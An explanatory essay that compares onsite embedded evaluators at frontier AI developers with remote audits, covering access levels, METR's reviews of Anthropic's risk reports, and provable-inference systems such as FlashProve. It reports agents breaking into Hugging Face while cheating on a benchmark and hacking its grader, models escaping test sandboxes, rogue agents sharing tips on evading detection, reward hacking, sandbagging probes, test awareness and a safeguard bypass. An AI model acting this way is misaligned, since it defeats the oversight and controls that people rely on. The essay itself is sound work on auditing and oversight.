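# Onsite Independent Verification of Frontier AI Developers, Compared with Remote Audits

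## What onsite verification means and why it was proposed

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In onsite verification, staff from an independent organisation work inside such a company for weeks or longer, checking its safety claims against its records, systems and people. The usual alternative is a remote audit, in which reviewers work with whatever the company sends them. Onsite verification is new to AI and took its present form over a few months in 2026.

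A developer can see how a model behaved at each stage of its training, what went wrong in tests, how its own engineers use the model before its public release, and which warnings staff raised and then dropped. Outsiders see only the finished product and what the developer chooses to write about it. Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

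Publishing everything would be a poor remedy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it withholds some material because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. A method for defeating a safeguard is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while a training technique is mainly valuable to rivals. Sometimes both reasons apply, and readers of a published report usually cannot tell which one led to a deletion. When the nonprofit METR published an analysis of the speed of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the many deletions on both grounds, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might have given other companies a roadmap for going faster. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development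 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder for others to check.

Onsite verification lets a few outsiders read what the public cannot and report their conclusions. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. It borrows the idea from finance. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* relays the argument that regulators station examiners in a large bank's offices because the bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. Instead of taking the developer's word, the public has to trust that the evaluators saw enough and were free to say what they saw.

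### The terms

People in the field use several terms for checking a developer's work, often loosely, which causes considerable confusion about what outsiders have established.

Evaluation means measuring what a model or a safeguard does, or judging a company's practices, against a test or standard. Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model this way before its public release and had four business days to do so.

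Verification means checking whether a specific claim by the developer is true. Suppose a developer states that it ran its biology tests on the same version of the model that it later released. Somebody has to compare the test records with the release records to check this, because asking the model more biology questions will not settle it.

An audit is a structured examination by outsiders that combines verification and evaluation and ends in a stated conclusion. Suppose a company says it monitors its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Auditors would read the company's description of the monitoring, check the logs to see whether it ran when the company says it did, plant forbidden behaviour to see whether the monitor catches it, and then give their opinion on whether the system works.

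In a remote audit, the auditors work from outside the company, using model access, shared documents, written answers and calls. For example, a team might read a developer's risk report, which is the developer's own argument about how much danger its models pose and why. The team might then query the model from its own office, send the developer questions, and publish its opinion of the report.

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside the developer for weeks or longer; OpenAI prefers the term "embedded assessor". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have worked at Anthropic in this way since October 2026, with company hardware and office space. They have what companies call employee-level or employee-like access, which is roughly the same access to internal tools, records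 and staff as the developer's own risk assessment team has. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that an outside researcher might test a model before release and report how it performed, whereas an embedded one could follow the model's development and look into the decisions behind its behaviour.

Inside a developer, verifiers can examine training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model. Over weeks or months, software on thousands of chips adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings, at first so that it predicts text well and later so that it earns rewards for completing tasks. The developer chooses the data, the tasks and the behaviour that earns a reward, and these choices may be very hard to infer from the finished model alone.

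A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers keep many checkpoints and typically release a late one. A test result applies to the checkpoint the testers had, and may not apply to the one the public gets.

Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, before its release or without any release, for work such as writing code, running experiments and helping to build the next model. The safeguards around a model in internal use can differ greatly from those around the public product. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but someone who tested only ChatGPT would have seen very little of the problem.

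### From informal pilots to a pledge

A few organisations do most of the independent work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates what frontier models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research tests models for deception and hidden pursuit of goals. Redwood Research is a nonprofit concerned with the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio covers biology.

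In the first well-known case of outside testing, the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. It did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. Many people took this for auditing, and METR eventually corrected them. "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," METR wrote. It said the projects were "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or research collaborations, and did not amount to meaningful oversight.

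METR's reasons roughly describe what a real audit would require. The work took place under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to deploy. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's own account of the tests, which METR quotes, the testers had several early versions of GPT-4 but never the final one, and they could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses. The released version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and weaknesses in these areas were among the factors that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that the testers would have to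 examine the final version, with fine-tuning of their own, before anyone could reliably judge its riskier abilities.

None of these conditions requires evaluators to work onsite. A company could give a remote team the final checkpoint, permission to fine-tune it, a right to publish and a role in the release decision. At that point METR wanted formal arrangements and access commitments for third-party evaluators, which it said it did not yet have, but it was not asking for onsite access. It left open whether governments, other organisations or METR itself should do the auditing. Anthropic later proposed regulation that would meet some of these aims. The Decoder reported that the proposed rules would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking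 out a lenient one.

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and giving outside testers better access to the model does not solve this problem. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute took part in testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. During a test the model told the evaluators that it thought they were testing it, and in about 13% of automated scenarios it gave signs of noticing that the conversation was artificial, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek account of Anthropic's findings. A model that recognises a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so the results may understate how readily it would break them elsewhere. NPR reported that by the autumn of 2026 Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, was warning that models had become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings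 where they believe that nobody is watching or controlling them. As test results become less useful, auditors have more need of other evidence, such as training records and logs of internal use, most of which stays inside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and data. The agents were being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark and were trying to cheat on it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets it had no instructions to attack, sacrificed individual agents for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored its performance. In similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, Claude models got out of test environments that the company had meant to seal off from the internet, and entered the real systems of outside organisations.

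METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research and then took on the Anthropic case. Tom's Guide reports that METR proposes to conduct such inquiries by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. All of that material is inside the company. Evaluators need not be based there permanently to see it, since a developer can invite them in after the event, as OpenAI did, but the developer then decides when they come. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier episode that OpenAI did not disclose until researchers found it. Rogue agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection. A team already inside OpenAI might have learned of this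 sooner, though nobody can show that it would have.

### What the companies promised in September 2026

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, three days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned, saying "Neither company is acting responsibly." In the essay, Amodei mainly argues for slowing down. He is alarmed because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which speeds up progress further, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested to him what a more capable swarm with similar faults might do. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The case for embedded evaluators does not depend on this forecast.

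Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. For the first step, he writes that each frontier developer should commit to "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and he names METR as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) in the training process as well as in finished models. Amodei writes that his own company, Anthropic, "is unilaterally committing to this step now."

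On social media he offered "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", slightly stronger wording than the essay's "ongoing" and "employee-like". Nolan also reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

Amodei calls the first step the key to the "verifiability" of any promise to slow down. A company that slows down while its rivals continue loses ground, so each has reason to doubt the others, and a press release will not remove that doubt. In a later passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training, deployment and safeguard practices it claims to follow. Their findings would serve both the public, which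 wants to know how dangerous the models are, and rival companies, which want to know whether the company is keeping its word. For rivals, verification in the strict sense may be enough.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied the same day. He wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same". The fuller version of his post in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* also includes the line "We'll have more to share soon". He gave no date, named no evaluator and did not mention a right to publish. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitments.

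Within days, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which surprised people who had expected METR. Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR pointed out that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed the voluntary agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside party checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company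 fixes any problems found. For the outside check, each company agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories did not specify a method for this assessment or agree on a common auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

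In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord had advocated "similar steps across the industry". That reading is generous, because the Accord's clause on outside assessment does not mention employee-level access, a permanent team or a right to publish. A company could satisfy the clause with a remote audit.

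## What can be checked from outside

Remote audits vary widely in depth. Some evaluators send questions through the same interface that customers use, while others read a developer's internal documents and interview its staff. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect and alter the model's internal workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model. They argued that auditors with only black-box access will miss failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. Developers have since shown outsiders much more of their models' written reasoning and of their own documents, but very little of the models' internals, at least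 until late 2025.

### Querying the model

In the simplest remote test, the evaluator gets access to the model's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. The evaluator prepares a set of tasks, runs them, scores the answers, and reads some of the transcripts to check that the scores are fair. If the model will act as an agent, the evaluator also needs a harness. This is the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it recover from mistakes, and a poor one can completely hide an ability the model has.

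OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators use a different setup for each of three kinds of claim. To test whether a model can do something, they should use the strongest realistic harness and a generous budget. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test whether a safeguard works, they should attack it as hard as a capable adversary would. A result from one setup can mislead when people use it to support another kind of claim. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, which is arguably the hardest case.

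The limit on how many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) a model can use may by itself change the result. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the highest limit, so even the best score was only a lower bound. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a person that long at a set success rate. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Evaluators also have to watch for tasks the model saw in training, tasks nobody could solve, and refusals that conceal an ability.

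Testing safeguards takes similar effort. Experts at the Institute found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern throughout a long interaction. A tester who only typed prompts might well have reported that the safeguards held.

Testing a model through an API can therefore show that it has a dangerous ability, if it completes the task without cheating, but cannot show that it lacks one. A model that fails with one evaluator's tools and budget may do better when a better-funded attacker uses it.

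### Removing the filters and reading the reasoning

Developers put filters around their public models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. To find out what a model can do without these protections, an evaluator needs a version that lacks them. The developer can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The evaluator runs the same tasks with and without the protections and compares the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity worked this way. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company also had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These tests can show that a model is dangerous without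 its safeguards and acceptable with them, which nobody could learn from the public version alone.

The other addition is the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Customers usually see a summary or nothing. Apollo Research showed why this text matters when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo implied to the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of suspicion that this was an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. OpenAI, which reported the results, treats this awareness as a reason for caution about the good behaviour.

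Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A developer that penalizes a model in training for writing down bad intentions may get a model that keeps the intentions but stops writing them down. Outsiders cannot tell this from the transcripts, because a model without bad intentions would produce the same text. They have to ask the developer how it trained the model.

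By November 2025, companies that used outside testers commonly gave them unfiltered access, though on different terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected those terms from published documents and a survey. OpenAI and xAI had provided helpful-only or similarly unrestricted models. Google had switched off its filters but limited how many requests testers could send. The longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google, and more than five at xAI. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for the flagship models of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had put the model into broad internal use, too late to inform that decision.

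### Working with the weights

An evaluator with white-box access works with the model's weights but does not need a copy of them. The developer can host the model in a secure environment on its own servers, where the evaluator can log in remotely, run experiments and export only the results.

Inside such an environment, an evaluator can fine-tune the model to search for hidden abilities. The evaluator can also compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that break the safeguards. Evaluators can record activations too, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A researcher might train a simple detector on these numbers to recognise when the model represents its situation as a test, and then run the detector on cases where the written reasoning never mentions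 testing. These findings can go beyond those from an API because they concern what the model could do after modification, or what it represents but does not state in its output. However, they are harder to interpret, and a detector that works on known examples may fail on new ones.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access, and its examples include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The access companies reported fell well short of this. Every company that described its outside testers' access, either to the Future of Life Institute or in its own documents, described some form of API.

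Weights are also of limited use to an organisation that lacks the resources to experiment on them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model into something dangerous. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review them, because it believed few organisations outside the large developers had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat them. Over several weeks the reviewers received transcripts and training details and sent back recommendations. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure, listed the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. The reviewers could judge whether the experiment was well designed, but they did not produce any of the results themselves.

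### Documents, questions and interviews

Reviewing a developer's own evidence is now the deepest kind of remote audit in regular use. The evaluator reads internal material, sends questions, and may interview staff if the company agrees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the best-documented early example.

In its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of either model sabotaging its developers or users in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine routes by which this might happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. For all nine, Anthropic relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no stable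 dangerous goals.

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft showing the passages it wanted to remove before publication and opened a shared chat channel for questions. METR received the full report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's alignment, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. It also got permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint.

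METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of attestations, which are formal statements by the developer that an evaluator may rely on. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, that it had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception, and that METR knew of every technique that would make the model perform better. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

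To test these answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also approach other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. The method was sensible, but one interview provides very little evidence.

METR's written questions exposed a mistake that Anthropic had not noticed, which counts in favour of remote review. Anthropic had first stated that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. However, METR depended on Anthropic to search its own records and report the result honestly. METR also received estimates of how much more computation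 had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, but said it could not directly verify them.

METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low, but disagreed with some of the reasoning. It thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad ends with little deliberation and without writing anything incriminating, and that Anthropic had been too confident that its tests would reveal this. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. After both sides revised their documents, 3 significant and 9 minor problems remained. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. Anthropic checked the review under a non-disclosure agreement before publication and changed nothing.

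When METR released the review, it said that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith and that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the process. It also said that it had criticised the company's case about the risk rather than building its own from the start. METR's *Featured Research* list includes two later reviews of this kind, a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a May review of the company's claims about automated AI research.

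### The four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise that METR began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This time METR built the case itself. It also examined whole companies instead of a single model just before release, so that it could cover internal use.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which appeared in May.

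The evidence was much more varied than in the 2025 review. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the team used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It collected incidents of deceptive or overreaching behaviour from public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It also relied on architectural information, which implied that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The team relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. Some evidence about monitoring came from a METR researcher who had worked inside Anthropic, so the pilot was not purely remote.

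METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to find it and shut it down.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier practice. OpenAI's standard terms, for instance, had required outside testers to get written approval before publishing. Participants saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could leave silently, for any reason, before it had approved the release of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others left.

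The companies could also remove or anonymise any private fact about themselves. METR flagged a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. METR also said that it needed good working relationships with the companies, so it did not contest every redaction, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. That seems fair. The pilot produced a much better-informed opinion about the industry than any outsider had offered before, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether a particular company had told the truth.

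### Proving which model answered

An evaluator who works through an API cannot tell which version of a model is responding. A company could test a careful model and serve a cheaper one, or an intruder could tamper with the replies. For this narrow problem, mathematical checks may be able to replace trust. *Sable* (2026), a paper on the subject, lists four possible sources of evidence: trusted hardware, repeating the computation, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proof.

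Some processors already on the market, known as trusted hardware, can run a program in a protected area and sign a certificate that identifies the code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an auditor compares the certificate with the published fingerprint of public source code. Public logs keep the certificates so that someone can check later what ran on a given day. The auditor has to trust the chip maker, and the chips do not protect against every kind of failure. Miller reports that a reselling service recently disconnected three AI providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three apparently runs only trusted hardware.

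Repeating the computation means running the same model on the same prompt and comparing the answers. Fingerprinting is a variant that takes less computation, in which the server supplies a compressed record of the model's activations. One such method, listed among research by fellows of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, needed only two output tokens to distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to four bits, and was almost never wrong. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that these checks require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have. This is a serious obstacle for the public but less so for auditors, because an evaluator with access to the weights in a secure environment could run the comparison there.

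Cryptographic proofs let an outsider check that an answer came from a particular set of weights without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, on 2 November. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with academic and industry collaborators. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short mathematical fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a prompt, expresses the whole calculation as a very large set of equations, and produces a zkSNARK, a compact proof that the equations hold for the committed weights, the prompt and the answer. The checker needs only the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, and the check fails if the answer came from different weights.

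Anthropic tested its provable inference prototype, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the results. Preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, took about 39 minutes. One high-end graphics processor proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checked it in 17 seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

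Proving still took 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally. That would be impractical for every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a few hundred replies chosen at random. Anthropic names independent evaluators among the possible users of such proofs, since they could confirm that the model they tested is the one offered to the public.

FlashProve cannot yet verify a commercial model's replies, for reasons other than cost. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while real conversations are often far longer. More importantly, it proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring next token. Commercial systems use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and usually choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of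 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail the strict test. FlashProve can allow some mismatches, but a passing proof is then weaker evidence.

Song, an independent researcher, responded within weeks with a preprint in which he tries to prove the calculation as commercial systems perform it. His system records the ordinary run and then checks random pieces of it, allowing for rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is bad and the system checks k pieces, it catches the provider with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. If half the work is bad, checking ten pieces gives a 99.9% chance of catching the provider. Song uses 105 pieces in each of three groups, because a dishonest provider could keep generating new proofs until one passed. But at the default setting, a provider can still skip just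 under half of the work on every reply and pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work means checking 691 pieces per group, which makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The main demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and took about seven and a half minutes of processor time.

A proof can also be valid when the model is bad. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes another such system, recounts early experiments in which converting a small model to whole numbers damaged it so much that it produced nonsense. A proof would have correctly tied that nonsense to the committed weights. Someone still has to test those weights, and no one can tell from the fingerprint how the developer trained them or what other models it runs internally.

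## Which safety claims need someone inside

Remote methods work better for checking a model that the developer has made available than for checking the developer's own conduct. People who want that conduct checked often ask for evaluators "inside" the company, which can mean giving evaluators deeper access to its tools, records and staff, or having them work on site.

### Depth and location

METR's team at Anthropic has deep access and works onsite. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

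Apollo Research is one of four organisations that OpenAI signed up on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an Apollo team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about whether its models could covertly work against their developers. The team gets access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers who can explain them. However, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can therefore investigate its own question in fair depth but has little freedom to look into others.

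Deep access does not have to mean working onsite. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for a future auditing industry, mentions two ways of letting auditors see sensitive material safely. The company can issue them monitored and secured devices, or they can work on its premises under controlled conditions. With such a device, an evaluator could in principle read training logs at home.

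| | Limited access | Deep access |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the building** | SecureBio, which had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release | Hypothetical: an evaluator at home with a company laptop that can search code, logs and internal messages |
| **Inside the building** | Apollo Research at OpenAI, with selected records and pre-approved staff | METR at Anthropic, with roughly the access of the company's risk assessment teams |

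An evaluator working from home is hypothetical, but many software engineers already work this way. METR's pilot with four companies was a partial step towards this arrangement, and afterwards METR called for clearer standards on what a company should disclose to its assessor.

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme is about depth of access, even when critics phrase it as a complaint about embedding. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) measures the programme against METR's request for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. That access depends on permissions rather than on being in the office, so an assessor could have it on a laptop at home.

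### The argument for presence

The case for putting people inside has four premises:

1. Important safety claims are about the organisation and not only about a model.
2. The evidence for those claims is in records that only the company holds.
3. A company that selects which records to send can mislead its reviewers without lying.
4. A person inside finds things they did not know to ask for.

The first premise has the most developed defence. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor assesses one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four kinds. An auditor may approve the flagship product while a riskier internal model runs with broader permissions. The company may change a filter, a tool or a system prompt after the audit, so that the approved configuration no longer exists. Components that are safe separately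 may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat complies with them during a long automated task. And a company may protect its public API well but its stored weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI says that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. An outsider who had only repeated the existing evaluations would presumably have missed the same failures.

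Leicht, who writes about AI policy, goes further and argues that oversight should focus on the company, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before anyone deploys a model. One could object that a sloppy company with harmless models is still harmless, and Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report relied partly on this kind of reasoning when it cited the limited abilities of Opus 4. I think the first premise holds despite this objection, because the reasoning gets weaker as models become more capable and covers only the models that somebody has tested. To apply it to a whole company, an auditor needs a complete list of the company's models, which is itself a fact about the organisation.

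The second premise is true of most of the evidence, with exceptions. Outside researchers needed no inside access to find the wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Ordinary organisational facts can be harder to find out. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) could only report both accounts. A few conversations with the people concerned would probably show whether they still do the same work with the same authority.

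Still, a good reviewer can learn a great deal from copies of a company's records. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version of Anthropic's report with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material was enough for METR to judge that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In particular, METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

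A reviewer who has only the report can reject an argument more easily than confirm one. For example, the reviewer can see from the report that a survey is too small to support a conclusion. But the reviewer needs other evidence to confirm that the survey took place as described and that nobody left out another survey with less favorable results.

METR's November analysis of Anthropic's pace drew on about eleven weeks of company data and interviews with employees. METR also compared the public risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company's published account can therefore give readers the wrong impression, and a reviewer with more of the record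 can correct it, though this doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish similarly said, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. He added that METR's analysis was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, so it supports giving reviewers deeper access but tells us little about whether they need to work onsite.

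If the problem is that the company selects the evidence, the obvious remedy is to let the auditor select it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw random samples of logs, compare private documents with public ones, and give employees protected channels for reporting omissions. When a company refuses access without a good reason, they say, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. All of this could be done remotely. Working onsite doesn't prevent the company from selecting the evidence, either. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and decides which staff the team can speak to. An onsite evaluator in those conditions still sees a selected part of the company. The third premise is true, but it supports giving auditors the right to choose the evidence,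 which a company can grant or refuse wherever they work.

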